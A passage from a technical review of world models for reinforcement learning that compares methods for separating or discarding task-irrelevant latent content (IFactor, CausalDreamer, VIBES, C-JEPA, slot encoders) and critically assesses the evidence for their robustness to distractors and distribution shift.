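|---|---|---|---|
| Plain background | 849 | 770 | 801 |
| Video background | 228 | 407 | 598 |
| Video and a sensor that the background disturbs | 212 | 261 | 563 |
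| Video and a shaky camera | 99 | 152 | 254 |

As in the STARWM control tasks, the agents faced the same distractors in training and testing, so the gains reflect better handling of irrelevant content, not robustness to distribution shift. The gains also depend on how the policy learns. The policies in the table learned from gradients passed through the world model. When Wang and colleagues instead trained policies with a standard model-free algorithm on the same kind of latent state, Denoised MDP and TIA scored about the same under video backgrounds (310 and 318). With the shaky camera, the model-free agent CURL scored 390, more than any of the world models, probably because it trains on randomly cropped images.

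*Iso-Dream* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) separates controllable from uncontrollable change differently and keeps both. Its RSSM has two branches, and an inverse-dynamics loss pushes the agent's effects into one of them. The policy uses forecasts from the other branch. A self-driving car, for instance, can predict how other vehicles will move and choose its action accordingly.

### IFactor and the parts that must be kept

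In *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023) argue that a policy needs every part of the state that affects the reward, directly or through later states, even the parts the agent can't control. For instance, a driver can't steer the surrounding cars but has to respond to them, and they respond in turn. A car that cuts in forces the next one to yield or block.

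The moving target square shows when the objection holds. Let $x$ be the block's position, $q$ the square's, and the reward

$$-(x-q)^2 = -x^2 + 2xq - q^2.$$

The middle term depends on both positions, so the reward is not a sum of a part for $x$ and a part for $q$. If the square is at $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, the best a policy without $q$ can do is leave the block at 0, for an average reward of $-1$. A policy that receives $q$ can reach a reward of 0. The curtain example has the same problem if opening the curtain takes effort. Suppose the light adds a reward equal to the brightness outside and the effort reduces the reward by 0.3. Opening the curtain then increases the reward only when the brightness exceeds 0.3, so the best action depends on the weather.

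The two papers' claims on this point conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues limit their claim to content that only adds to the reward, and they give traffic lights as an example of something a driver can't ignore. A Denoised MDP that fitted the moving square exactly would have to store $q$ with the controllable part. In practice its loss penalizes keeping $q$ there, so a trained model might leave it out. IFactor, the method of Liu and colleagues, can have the opposite problem. If sunshine adds 1 to every reward regardless of what the agent does, IFactor classes the weather as relevant, although no decision depends on it.

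IFactor has four groups that can influence one another over time:

| Group | The model forecasts it from |
|---|---|
| Controllable, reward-relevant | Both relevant groups and the action |
| Uncontrollable, reward-relevant | Both relevant groups |
| Controllable, reward-irrelevant | All groups and the action |
| Uncontrollable, reward-irrelevant | All groups |

The policy reads the two relevant groups. Neither depends on the irrelevant groups, so the model can roll them forward alone.

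Liu and colleagues prove that the groups are identifiable in blocks, meaning that each learned group is an invertible function of the corresponding true group and contains nothing from the others. The proof assumes that the image and the future rewards together determine all the hidden variables, including noise that affects the rewards. The dependence must also vary enough from state to state, which rules out a purely linear one. The argument has three main steps:

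1. A change of action directly changes only the controllable groups. If a learned uncontrollable group contained a controllable variable, its distribution would change with the action too, which the model's structure forbids.
2. Future rewards depend only on the relevant groups, and a similar argument separates these from the irrelevant ones.
3. The controllable, relevant group is the overlap between the sets found in the first two steps. The other three groups follow by elimination.

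In the block scene, the theorem therefore allows a learned group to mix the block with the gripper but not with the lamp. Cao and colleagues' conditions allow the same.

IFactor's groups matched the true ones with an average $R^2$ of 0.98 in both directions on simulated data that met the assumptions and had two hidden variables in each group. Denoised MDP scored 0.34 and 0.37. These scores come from a nonlinear regression, so they measure separation between groups but not between variables in the same group.

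IFactor's labels don't always match the everyday meaning of the words. "Controllable" refers to the effect of an action within a single time step. In CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole, the model put the cart's position in the controllable group and the pole's angle in the uncontrollable one, because a push reaches the pole one step later. In a RoboDesk task, a robot presses a button to turn a television screen green and is rewarded for how green the screen is. IFactor classed the greenness as irrelevant because it adds no information once the state of the arm and button is known.

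The evidence for the objection includes a RoboDesk comparison in which policies that read both relevant groups did better than policies that read only the controllable one. But the uncontrollable group can hold parts of the robot's own state that respond one step late, so the comparison doesn't show that the policies needed information about things truly beyond the agent's control. IFactor's overall return in this task was about the same as Denoised MDP's. It did better in control tasks with video backgrounds, where each test had three runs.

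### CausalDreamer: adding the split to a pretrained model

These methods train an RSSM from scratch. In a Dreamer 4-style model, the tokenizer is already frozen, so any split has to be added afterwards. CausalDreamer, which Jha and colleagues presented in October 2026, adds a split to Hansen and Wang's model, whose tokenizer turns each frame into 4,096 numbers, arranged as 64 vectors of 64.

1. Four small networks each read the whole code and output a group of 1,024 numbers. The two networks for controllable content also receive the previous action.
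2. A decoder $Q$ rebuilds the tokenizer's code from all four groups, and a reward predictor $h$ reads only the two reward-relevant groups. With $v_t$ for the tokenizer's code, $z_t$ for the four groups together, $z_t^{R}$ for the two relevant ones and CE for cross-entropy, a standard prediction loss, the training loss is
$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fac}} = \|Q(z_t) - v_t\|^2 + 0.1\,\mathrm{CE}\bigl(h(z_t^{R}),\, r_t\bigr).$$
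3. Jha and colleagues then freeze these networks and fine-tune the pretrained dynamics model for 30,000 steps to predict $z_t$ in place of $v_t$.

The new code has the same shape as the old one, so the dynamics model's architecture can stay the same. The decoder starts as the identity, which keeps the new code close to the one the dynamics model already handles.

The loss draws reward information into the relevant groups, but it has no term that removes that information from the other groups or the background from the relevant ones. The controllable groups take the action as input, but no term requires them to represent the action's effects, and Jha and colleagues did not test whether they do.

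For the evaluation, a planner sampled 256 sequences of 32 actions, refined them over four rounds and chose among them by total predicted reward. Each model played 20 episodes of each task. Scores are scaled so that random actions get 0 and the best expert demonstration gets 1.

| Tasks | Pretrained model | Fine-tuned without the split | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 clean tasks from the training data | 0.175 | 0.167 | 0.199 |
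| 6 altered versions of clean tasks | 0.246 | – | 0.307 |
| 4 new environments | 0.028 | – | −0.055 |

The middle column is the control for extra training. Jha and colleagues report it only for the clean tasks, on the first 10 seeds, so the altered tasks have no such control.

The gain on clean tasks is small and uneven. CausalDreamer beat the pretrained model on six tasks and did worse on four. Most of the average gain comes from Finger Turn, where the score rose from 0.067 to 0.237. Without that task, the averages are 0.187 and 0.195. Jha and colleagues ran no significance tests, and with 20 episodes per task, such differences could be due to chance.

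Comparing each altered task with its clean original tests robustness more directly than comparing the averages:

| Change | Pretrained, clean → altered | CausalDreamer, clean → altered |
|---|---|---|
| Background, Cup Catch | 0.120 → 0.088 | 0.172 → 0.175 |
| Background, Finger Turn | 0.067 → 0.087 | 0.237 → 0.316 |
| Cube replaced by a banana | 0.019 → 0.005 | 0.072 → 0.222 |
| Maze layout, first maze | 0.447 → 0.260 | 0.494 → 0.240 |
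| Maze layout, second maze | 0.524 → 0.388 | 0.398 → 0.363 |
| Maze layout, third maze | 0.568 → 0.647 | 0.569 → 0.527 |

The pretrained model scored close to random with both the familiar and the new backgrounds, so a split had little lost performance to recover. CausalDreamer did better with both. Its larger advantage on the altered tasks depends on the banana task. Over the other five tasks, it leads by 0.029 in the clean versions and 0.030 in the altered ones.

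CausalDreamer scored lower than the pretrained model on all three altered mazes. A maze's walls affect the reward and lie outside the agent's control, so the code should represent them. The re-encoding networks may incorrectly encode layouts they never trained on, but Jha and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Swapping the background

Jha and colleagues also tested the split itself. They ran Cup Catch and Finger Turn twice from the same starting state with the same actions, once with the clean background and once with the altered one. The two episodes had the same physical states and rewards, so any difference between the codes came from the background. The test used 10 seeds and 96 steps per episode.

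| Share of the change in the code | Cup Catch | Finger Turn |
|---|---|---|
| CausalDreamer, reward-irrelevant groups | 79% | 74% |
| CausalDreamer, reward-relevant groups | 21% | 26% |
| Tokenizer's code, parts matching the irrelevant groups | 44% | 46% |
| Tokenizer's code, parts matching the relevant groups | 56% | 54% |

The test changed only the background, so it is stronger evidence about mixing than a probe of the whole state. In the tokenizer's code, the background affects every part about equally. The re-encoding moves most of the background's influence out of the relevant groups, but a fifth to a quarter remains.

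Each group's share of the change depends on the scale of its numbers, so a group with larger values could account for more of the change without separating anything better. Jha and colleagues did not run the opposite swap, moving the ball while keeping the background, which would show whether relevant content stays in the relevant groups. They also did not compare codes across the tasks where the layout or object changed.

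The planner also doesn't use the separation. When the dynamics model predicts the next code, its prediction for each group can depend on the action and all the other groups. The reward output that ranks the plans takes all four groups as input, so if the background disturbs an irrelevant group, the disturbance can still reach the predicted reward. Jha and colleagues suggest restricting which groups the action can affect and which groups the reward output can use.

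### Discarding irrelevant content with bisimulation

Another family of methods removes irrelevant content rather than storing it in a separate part of the latent state. These methods use bisimulation, a rule for deciding which states an agent can treat as the same. Two states are bisimilar if every action yields the same rewards from both and leads to the same groups of bisimilar states with the same probabilities. For example, if the task is to push a block to a square, two scenes that differ only in their lamps are bisimilar. A latent state that stores everything also satisfies the rule, so these methods need additional pressure to merge as many bisimilar states as possible.

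HRSSM, from Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models*, removes DreamerV3's decoder and trains the distance $d$ between two codes to match a target:

$$\bigl(d(s_i, s_j) - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, d(\hat s_{i+1}, \hat s_{j+1})\bigr)^2.$$

The target is the difference in reward plus the distance between the predicted next codes, discounted by $\gamma$. Two scenes that differ only in the lamp have the same reward and similar futures, so the loss pulls their codes together. The predicted futures come from a learned model, which may be noisy. Sun and colleagues therefore also hide random blocks of the video and train the code of the masked video to match the code of the full video. Random masks can hide something important, such as the thin pole in CartPole, and Sun and colleagues suggest this is why two other methods did slightly better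 there.

VIBES, which Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, presented in November 2026, avoids distances. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \left[\log \frac{p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})}{p^*(s_t \mid \text{full history})} + \log p(r_t \mid s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The denominator is the prediction of an adversary, a second network that predicts the next code from all past images and actions. On average the first term can't exceed zero, and it reaches zero only when the latent state predicts its own future as well as the full history does. The second term trains the state to predict the reward. Freed and colleagues prove that if both predictions can be exact, the best solutions group histories by a bisimulation. Neither term penalises storing information about the lamp. The encoder discourages it instead, by adding fixed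 noise to a code of limited size.

The trials compared the methods on six control tasks with moving video backgrounds, changing body colours and a moving camera. The agents trained for 500,000 steps and were tested on background videos absent from training. Two robot tasks placed the arm in front of real indoor scenes that stayed fixed during each episode.

| Method | Six distracted control tasks | Lift Cube | Turn Faucet |
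|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 (10.5 million parameters) | 277 | 607 | 851 |
| HRSSM (11.0 million) | 599 | 284 | 278 |
| VIBES (3.3 million) | 701 | 562 | 757 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 | 509 | 365 |

HRSSM more than doubled DreamerV3's return on the control tasks here, but barely helped in VIGOR's tests, which used only clean scenes for training. This supports VIGOR's explanation that a loss like HRSSM's needs irrelevant variation in the training scenes to help.

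The order reverses on the robot tasks. The HRSSM figures come from Sun and colleagues, who measured DreamerV3 at 138 on Turn Faucet, whereas it scored 851 in the newer tests. The two teams used different implementations of DreamerV3, so HRSSM's original lead on this task may reflect a weak baseline. VIBES and the larger DreamerV3 did not differ significantly on either task, though VIBES has about a third as many parameters.

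Freed and colleagues also examined what the states encode. For each of 5,000 frames, they found the five most similar latent states from other episodes and counted how many showed the same indoor scene. About 1% would match if the background had no influence. On Lift Cube, 8% matched for VIBES and 41% for DreamerV3. DreamerV3 organised its states largely by background, yet performed as well as VIBES. Irrelevant content seems to do little harm when the background is static and the model has enough capacity to encode it.

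### Bisimulation without a reward

*JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts et al., 2026) applies the idea to a model that learns without rewards. It starts from DINO-WM, whose frozen image encoder describes each of 196 image patches with 384 numbers. A second encoder compresses each patch to 32 numbers and is trained with HRSSM's distance loss, without the reward term. A regulariser keeps the numbers spread out to prevent collapse. Ordinary regularisers would preserve the strongest direction in the pretrained features, which mostly carries background and layout, so this one preserves only the other directions.

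The tests changed the background or added moving dots but kept the physics the same. "Average loss" is the mean relative drop in success across five such changes, with 50 attempts per condition.

| Task and model | Success, original background | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, DINO-WM | 80% | 21.5% |
| PointMaze, DINO-WM trained with varied backgrounds | 82% | 7.8% |
| PointMaze, JEPA-Bisim | 78% | −3.1% |
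| Push-T, DINO-WM | 48% | 47.6% |
| Push-T, JEPA-Bisim | 36% | 7.8% |

In Push-T, where both models trained on only 1,000 samples, JEPA-Bisim reached fewer goals than DINO-WM with the original background. In the changed scenes it reached more, with an average success rate of about 33% against 25% for DINO-WM.

Bisimulation probably explains only part of this robustness. JEPA-Bisim was trained with one background, so training never compared the same scene against two backgrounds. When Toso and colleagues used the same method to train an image encoder from scratch, the average loss in PointMaze was 29.4%, worse than plain DINO-WM. The pretrained features, the smaller code and the special regulariser all appear to matter.

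### What is lost when the task changes

Bisimulation keeps the information that one reward requires. In Reacher, VIBES gave similar codes to scenes that differ only by a rotation of the arm and target around the centre, since the same joint movements solve both. If a new task rewarded pointing the arm upwards, the agent would need the missing angle. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has to relearn the representation when the reward changes. JEPA-Bisim doesn't tie the code to one reward, but it may still drop content that never affects motion, such as a block's colour. Without the colour, a robot can't follow an instruction to push the red block.

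CausalDreamer sorts the latent state into four groups that together must reconstruct the tokenizer's code, so content that is irrelevant now remains available for later use. A new reward would still require sorting again, because the reward defines two of the four labels.

DisWM (*Disentangled World Models*, 2025) learns to separate factors before it receives any reward. It pretrains a video-prediction model on distracting videos without actions, under a constraint that favours a disentangled code. It then transfers that code to a world model, which keeps a similar constraint while it learns from actions and rewards. Locatello and colleagues proved that such a constraint isn't guaranteed to find the true factors from unlabelled images alone, though the actions in the second stage may help. DisWM also learns from more video than an agent that starts from scratch, so a higher return doesn't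 by itself show that the disentangled code was the cause.

### Separation, extra losses and extra training

Freed and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison of losses. They kept VIBES's architecture but replaced its objective with Dreamer-style reconstruction, which lowered the average return on the distracted control tasks from 701 to 417. Training with only the reward and prediction losses, without the adversary, gave a return of 606, which kept about two thirds of the gain over reconstruction. VIBES does not split its latent state into groups, so the result concerns discarding content rather than disentangling it.

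Besides the restricted forecasts, IFactor can use losses that reward the relevant groups for predicting the return and the controllable groups for predicting the action, and penalise the other groups for doing so. When Liu and colleagues removed these losses, the groups became mixed in RoboDesk and in Reacher with a video background and a shaky camera, and Reacher's return fell substantially. Removing the losses changed both the mixing and the training signal, so the comparison doesn't show which of them lowered the return. IFactor did not use these losses in most of the other control tasks.

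CausalDreamer's fine-tuned control rules out extra training of the dynamics model as the explanation on clean tasks, but it doesn't rule out the other changes. CausalDreamer's code was also trained on rewards, received the previous action and passed through new networks, and any of these could help even without a split. A closer control would keep the new networks and the reward loss, but let the reward predictor read all four groups and give the action to every group.

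The RoboDesk experiment with IFactor comes closest to isolating the benefit of a split. Liu and colleagues trained new policies on different combinations of latent groups from an already trained world model. Policies that used only the two relevant groups got higher returns than policies that used all four. Extra losses in the world model can't explain this difference, because the policies shared the same learned representation. The separation helped by letting the policy leave out the irrelevant groups. The comparison covers one task, with the same kinds of distractor in training and testing. It also doesn't test a mixed version of the relevant groups, such as a rotated copy, so it can't show whether mixing alone lowers the return.

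## Studies that vary the quality of the representation

Most trials of split latent states compare one new method with a few older ones that differ from it in many ways. Another approach is to train many encoders that separate a scene to different degrees, give each one the same kind of predictor or policy, and check whether better separation goes with better performance. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* does this for whole objects. *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (Träuble, Dittadi et al., 2021) does it for single factors such as position and colour.

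### Object slots

An object slot is one of several latent vectors, each meant to represent one object in the scene. The usual way to compute slots is Slot Attention, which starts from a feature vector $f_j$ for each image patch and a fixed number of slots $s_k$. In simplified form it repeats two steps:

$$A_{jk} = \frac{\exp(s_k \cdot f_j)}{\sum_l \exp(s_l \cdot f_j)}, \qquad s_k \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j A_{jk}\, f_j}{\sum_j A_{jk}}.$$

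The weights for each patch sum to 1 across the slots, so a higher weight for one slot means lower weights for the others. Each slot then becomes the weighted average of the patches. In the block scene, the gripper, the block, the target square and the background might each have their own slot by the end of training.

Slots separate objects, but they don't necessarily separate the factors that describe each object. The block's slot still holds the block's position, angle and colour in one vector, typically of 128 numbers, and may mix them in any way. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (Dittadi, 2022) accordingly treats disentangled and object-centric representations as separate subjects.

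### C-JEPA: hiding whole objects

Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-JEPA*, argue that slots alone are not enough. A predictor can forecast each object fairly well by continuing its past motion, without learning how objects affect one another. Their model, C-JEPA, makes this harder by hiding whole objects during training:

1. A frozen encoder called VideoSAUR turns each frame into slots. For Push-T there are four, one for each of the three objects and one for the background.
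2. Training hides up to two randomly chosen slots throughout a history of three frames, except in the earliest frame, which identifies the missing object.
3. A substitute token $\tilde z^i_\tau = \phi(z^i_{t_0}) + e_\tau$ replaces each hidden slot. Here $\phi$ is a linear map of the slot in the earliest frame $t_0$, and $e_\tau$ is a learned vector that marks the time.
4. A transformer predicts the hidden past slots and all the future slots, and the loss is the squared error on both.

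When the block's slot is hidden, the model receives the block's starting position, what the gripper did and the robot's actions, and must infer the block's current position. At test time, it receives the whole history and only predicts future states.

Nam and colleagues compared C-JEPA with DINO-WM, which predicts the features of all 196 image patches, and with two models that use slots without hiding any of them. OC-DINO-WM keeps DINO-WM's predictor but replaces the patches with slots, and OC-JEPA uses C-JEPA's predictor. The slot models use six vectors per frame: four slots, the action, and proprioception (a reading of the agent's own body state).

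| Model | Input per frame | Push-T success |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 196 vectors of 384 numbers | 91.3% |
| OC-DINO-WM | 6 vectors of 128 numbers | 60.7% |
| OC-JEPA | 6 vectors of 128 numbers | 76.0% |
| C-JEPA | 6 vectors of 128 numbers | 88.7% |

The scores are consistent with 150 attempts per model. If so, C-JEPA reached four fewer goals than DINO-WM and 19 more than OC-JEPA, so the gain from hiding objects is unlikely to be chance. C-JEPA used about 1% as many input numbers as DINO-WM and planned 50 episodes in 673 seconds instead of 5,763. Replacing patches with slots clearly hurt performance on its own, since OC-DINO-WM scored about 30 points lower than DINO-WM.

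Hiding objects helped more on CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding objects with questions about them. With VideoSAUR slots, accuracy on counterfactual questions rose from 47.7% with no hidden objects to 68.8% with four. With slots from SAVi, an older encoder, accuracy rose from 41.1% with no hidden objects to a peak of 60.2% with two, then fell to 34.1% with four. The best number of hidden objects therefore depended on the encoder. All these tests used the same kind of scenes as training, so they do not measure robustness to distribution shift.

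### Predictive neighbours need not be causes

Nam and colleagues describe what the model learns with a concept they call the influence neighbourhood. For a hidden object, this is the smallest set of visible variables that predicts its state as well as all the visible variables together:

$$p(z^i_t \mid \text{everything visible}) = p(z^i_t \mid \mathcal{N}_t(i)).$$

They prove that a predictor that ignores part of this neighbourhood cannot reach the lowest possible error on the hidden slots, which follows almost directly from the definition. They also state that the neighbourhood is a predictive set, not an estimate of the true causes, because it can include variables that share a hidden cause with the object or are affected by it.

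For example, suppose a push moves a light block by 2 and a heavy block by 1, and the two look alike. Half the blocks are heavy, and 90% of the heavy blocks were recorded under a bright lamp and 90% of the light ones under a dim lamp. If the model does not use the lamp, its best prediction of the movement is 1.5, with a mean squared error of 0.25. If it uses the lamp, it predicts 1.1 in bright light and 1.9 in dim light, and the error falls to 0.09. The lamp therefore belongs to the block's influence neighbourhood, although switching it has no effect on the block. If the correlation between brightness and weight reverses, the error of the model that uses the lamp rises to 0.73, while the error of the model that does not stays at 0.25.

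Nam and colleagues call hiding an object a latent intervention, but it changes only what the predictor can see. An intervention in Pearl's sense would change the scene itself, by switching the lamp or replacing the block, and would show that the lamp doesn't matter. Hiding slots in recorded data can't show this. For the same reason, Resani and Shi's sparse action mask could select a nuisance variable.

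### A sweep over slot quality

VideoSAUR's slots are poor on Push-T, splitting single objects across several slots and blending them with the background, yet C-JEPA plans well with them. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* therefore tests whether slot quality matters for planning at all. The study trained an encoder called SlotContrast on frozen features from DINOv3, a network pretrained on a large image collection. It saved copies of the encoder at intermediate stages of training, then trained a world model of the same design on each copy and planned with the same method. The world model uses C-JEPA's predictor, without hidden slots or body input.

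They measured slot quality with two scores that compare the image region each slot covers with the true outlines of the objects. FG-ARI is based on whether the slots group pairs of object pixels as the true outlines do. It is 1 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one. To compute mBO, one finds the slot region that best overlaps each object, divides the shared area by the combined area, and averages over objects. If a slot and an object each cover 100 pixels and share 80, the overlap is 80/120, or 0.67. They used versions of both scores that also require a slot to follow the same object from frame to frame.

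Across the saved encoders, planning success on Push-T correlated with FG-ARI (0.96) and mBO (0.94). The gains levelled off once the slots were good, and did so early in OGBench-Cube, where a simulated robot arm moves a cube. The pixel-area problem affects the scores there too. The arm is large and easy to outline, so it dominates them, while the small cube that the task depends on contributes little.

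The correlation of 0.96 does not isolate the effect of separation, because the encoders came from different stages of training. An encoder trained for longer may also record positions more accurately and give steadier codes, and any of these improvements could raise both planning success and the slot scores. One could use a probe to measure how accurately each encoder's slots give the block's position, then compare encoders that are equally accurate.

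VideoSAUR offers a second comparison. With the same predictor, and without hidden slots or body input, it reached 74.7% of goals, while the fully trained SlotContrast reached 84.7%. Poor separation therefore lowered the success rate by at most ten points. The predictor reads all the slots together, so it can recover much of the information that poor separation scatters among them. Some of the gap may also come from the planner, which compares the two kinds of slots with the goal differently. SlotContrast keeps each object in the same slot, so the planner can sum the squared distances slot by slot. VideoSAUR can swap slots between frames, so the planner must first find the pairing of predicted and goal slots with the smallest total distance, and a wrong pairing can make a bad plan look good.

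### When hiding objects helps

The Tübingen team also repeated C-JEPA's main comparison with both encoders, with and without the body input. The table gives Push-T success rates averaged over three runs.

| Encoder | Body input | No slots hidden | One hidden | Two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | yes | 85.3% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| SlotContrast | no | 84.7% | 72.0% | 34.0% |
| VideoSAUR | yes | 73.3% | 85.3% | 83.3% |
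| VideoSAUR | no | 74.7% | 52.0% | 49.3% |

Hiding slots helped only when the weaker encoder was combined with the body input, where it added 12 points. This reproduces the gain that Nam and colleagues found with the same encoder and input. Without the body input, hiding slots hurt both encoders, and hiding two slots cut SlotContrast's success by more than half. Adding the body input without hiding slots made almost no difference to either encoder.

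The team thinks that hiding slots led the model to use the body reading as a shortcut instead of learning how objects interact. The reading contains direct information about the agent, so the model can fill in the agent's hidden slot without using the block. With good slots, the model needs neither hidden slots nor the body reading. On OGBench-Cube, SlotContrast without the body reading reached 72.7% with no hidden slots and 70.0% with one, a difference within the variation between runs.

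The results weaken the claim that C-JEPA's Push-T gain comes from learning interactions, but they do not refute its gains on CLEVRER, where there is no agent and no body reading.

### Shifts in colour, size and shape

To test robustness, the team trained each model on one version of a scene and then changed one thing at a time, without further training. In Push-T, they changed the blue agent to red, yellow or black, changed the white background to red, blue or black, scaled objects to half or one and a half times their size, and replaced the T-shaped block with an L, a square or a bar. In OGBench-Cube, they also changed the floor colour and the strength of the light, and turned the camera by five degrees.

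They compared the SlotContrast model with DINO-WM and LeWorldModel, and reported the following pattern:

- When an object's colour changed, the slot model kept the highest success rate, DINO-WM lost a moderate amount, and LeWorldModel collapsed.
- A new background colour was hard for all three and worst for LeWorldModel.
- All three failed when an object changed shape.
- On OGBench-Cube, the slot model and DINO-WM stayed close to their usual success under every change, while background colour and camera angle brought LeWorldModel near the level of random actions.

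The OGBench-Cube result is less impressive than it appears because random actions succeed 48% of the time. An attempt counts as a success if the cube ends within 4 cm of its goal, wherever the arm is. The slot model normally scores about 73%, so it could lose only about 25 points before doing no better than random actions.

A new shape also changes how a block moves on contact, so a model with perfectly separated slots would still predict the wrong movement. Separated slots might help the model learn the new physics faster, but the team tested only zero-shot performance.

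### Frozen features or slots?

The slot model and DINO-WM, which both use features from a frozen, pretrained network, coped better than LeWorldModel, which learns its encoder from the task's own images. The Tübingen team concludes that pretrained features are probably the main source of robustness to new colours, with slots adding a little. This fits VIGOR's finding that encoders fail mainly on kinds of images that were not in their training data. DINOv2, the network behind DINO-WM, was trained on more than 100 million varied images, whereas LeWorldModel was trained only on images of a blue agent on a white table.

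Another explanation is possible, because the models also differ in how they divide the image. LeWorldModel summarises the whole frame in one vector of 192 numbers, so a new background can shift every number the planner uses. DINO-WM's planner averages the error over 196 patches. If the agent covers four of them, a new agent colour directly affects about 2% of the terms in that average, although the encoder's attention spreads some of the change further. The slot model confines most of the change to one of its four slots. Part of the robustness may therefore come from keeping different regions or objects apart, which is a form of separation. Testing a model that plans with a single frozen DINO vector for the whole image would help distinguish the two explanations, as would testing a slot model on features trained from scratch.

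Toso and colleagues argue that larger pretrained networks will not solve the problem by themselves, because they extract information irrelevant to control. But their own method was much less robust without pretrained features, which supports the Tübingen team's conclusion.

A model's prediction error can also understate its sensitivity to colour. When Maes and colleagues introduced LeWorldModel, they changed an object's colour partway through a recording and measured how far the next code differed from the prediction. The error rose only slightly, and not by a statistically significant amount, while suddenly moving the object to a random place produced a sharp peak. By that measure the model is more sensitive to physics than to colour, yet a colour change was enough to ruin its planning.

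### Two pictures of DINO-WM

The finding that DINO-WM is fairly robust seems to contradict *stable-worldmodel*, where DINO-WM reached at most 18% of Push-T goals after a change in colour, size or shape. Both studies used the same software platform and trained on expert demonstrations.

Most of the difference probably comes from how well the models did before any shift. Both studies can take a test from a recording, with one frame as the start and a later frame as the goal. In *stable-worldmodel*, the unaltered baseline used recordings of a random policy, and DINO-WM reached only 20% of those goals. The Tübingen team's scores without any shift, such as 84.7% for the slot model, are at the level that models reach on goals from expert recordings. If the team's shift tests also used expert recordings, DINO-WM began at around 90% there, so its score could fall much further.

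The two studies agree better when each score is divided by the same model's score without the change:

| Push-T change, *stable-worldmodel* | LeWorldModel keeps | DINO-WM keeps |
|---|---|---|
| New agent colour | 24% | 90% |
| New block colour | 43% | 90% |
| New background colour | 12% | 50% |
| New agent size | 43% | 20% |

For colours, the order matches the one in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*. The figures for DINO-WM are rough, because 90% of its baseline means 18% success instead of 20%, a difference of about one attempt in 50. The result for agent size is the opposite and is harder to reconcile.

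Other differences between the protocols matter less. The Tübingen team fixed the altered colours in advance, whereas the platform can also draw them at random in each episode, so the severity of the changes may differ. Maes and colleagues limited DINO-WM to 50 steps per attempt in their first tests, twice the minimum needed, while the original DINO-WM work set no limit. The limit can't explain the low scores, because DINO-WM still reached 94% of expert goals under it. It is unclear why random-policy goals hurt DINO-WM so much more than LeWorldModel. Running every model on the same start and goal pairs, once from expert and once from random recordings, with the same fixed colours, would settle most of the disagreement.

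### 240 autoencoders and a robot finger

Träuble and colleagues tested the separation of individual factors more directly. Their scene contains a robot finger with three joints and a cube in a shallow bowl. Seven factors vary: the three joint angles, the cube's two position coordinates, its rotation and its colour.

They trained 240 variational autoencoders on still images of this scene. Each network compresses an image into a code of ten numbers and rebuilds the image from it, while a penalty keeps the code close to independent standard Gaussians. Half of the networks were $\beta$-VAEs, which multiply the penalty by a factor $\beta$ of 1, 2 or 4. The other half also learned from weak supervision that encourages disentanglement. With ten random seeds for each setting, the resulting codes ranged from heavily mixed to almost perfectly disentangled.

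Träuble and colleagues then froze each encoder and trained policies with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard model-free algorithm. Each policy received the code together with the joint angles and velocities, and learned either to reach the cube or to push it to a goal. They trained 4,800 policies for reaching and 960 for pushing, then repeated the training with a penalty on the first layer's weights, for 11,520 policies in total.

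During training the cube had four of the eight colours that the encoder had seen. The tests then moved further away in stages:

- the other four colours, new to the policy but familiar to the encoder;
- colours that were new to both;
- a sphere in place of the cube;
- the real robot, with no further training.

### What predicted robustness

Success at the reaching task correlated weakly with some disentanglement scores when the colours were new only to the policy. There was no correlation when the colours were also new to the encoder.

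Träuble and colleagues suspected that even the weak correlation was due to informativeness, meaning how accurately a small network can predict the true factors from a code. Disentangled codes tend to be more informative. To adjust for this, they subtracted from each policy's reward the average reward for the five encoders closest to its own in informativeness. For example, if a policy earns 0.80 and its five neighbours average 0.78, informativeness does not explain the remaining 0.02. These remainders no longer correlated with disentanglement. The results for pushing were similar.

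A fully connected policy can unmix the code it reads, so it should gain little from separate factors. The penalty on first-layer weights addressed this by favouring policies that use only a few of the code's ten numbers, which is easier if each number carries one factor. The penalty made the policies more robust in general, but robustness still had no clear link with disentanglement.

A simple proxy task predicted robustness much better. A small network learns to predict the true factors from the codes of cubes in some colours, and the test measures its errors on other colours:

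$$\text{GS} = -\frac{1}{6}\sum_{j \neq \text{colour}} \mathbb{E}_{\text{new colours}}\,|\hat y_j - y_j|.$$

Here $y_j$ is the true value of a factor, scaled so that the six errors are comparable, and $\hat y_j$ is the prediction. This generalisation score correlated significantly with the policies' rewards under the matching shift, most strongly when the colours were also new to the encoder. Most of the correlation came from the cube's position and rotation. A policy stayed robust if its encoder still gave the right position for a cube of an unfamiliar colour. Training a reaching policy takes about 1,000 times as much computation as the proxy task.

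Reconstruction error and prediction accuracy in familiar conditions, which researchers can compute without any shifted data, were less useful. They predicted success when only the policy faced new colours, but not when the encoder did. The proxy task needs a few labelled images from the new conditions, so it can help choose an encoder only for a shift that researchers foresee.

On the real robot, Träuble and colleagues ran 960 reaching policies with a red cube. The generalisation scores again correlated with success, and encoders trained on images with added noise transferred better. They then chose 50 high-scoring policies and tested them with green and blue cubes. About 80% brought the finger within 5 cm of the cube. Some pushing policies chosen in the same way also moved the real cube to its goal.

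### How far the result reaches

The study is strong evidence that disentanglement, as usually scored, does not make this kind of policy robust to new colours. It is weaker evidence about the harder cases in earlier sections. Each training episode used a cube colour chosen at random from four, so a policy could learn to ignore colour whether or not the code mixed it with position. The experiment did not test policies trained with colour tied to position, where a separate coordinate for colour would be most useful.

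The policies were also model-free, so they neither predicted future codes nor planned by distance in the latent space. They therefore could not make the error of a dynamics network that learned the effects of pushes only in dim light and applied them in bright light. The finding about the encoder should still apply to world models, because a world model that starts from a wrong position will plan from it. The finding about separation may not apply, because learning the effect of an action from a mixed code is a different task from reading a position out of it.

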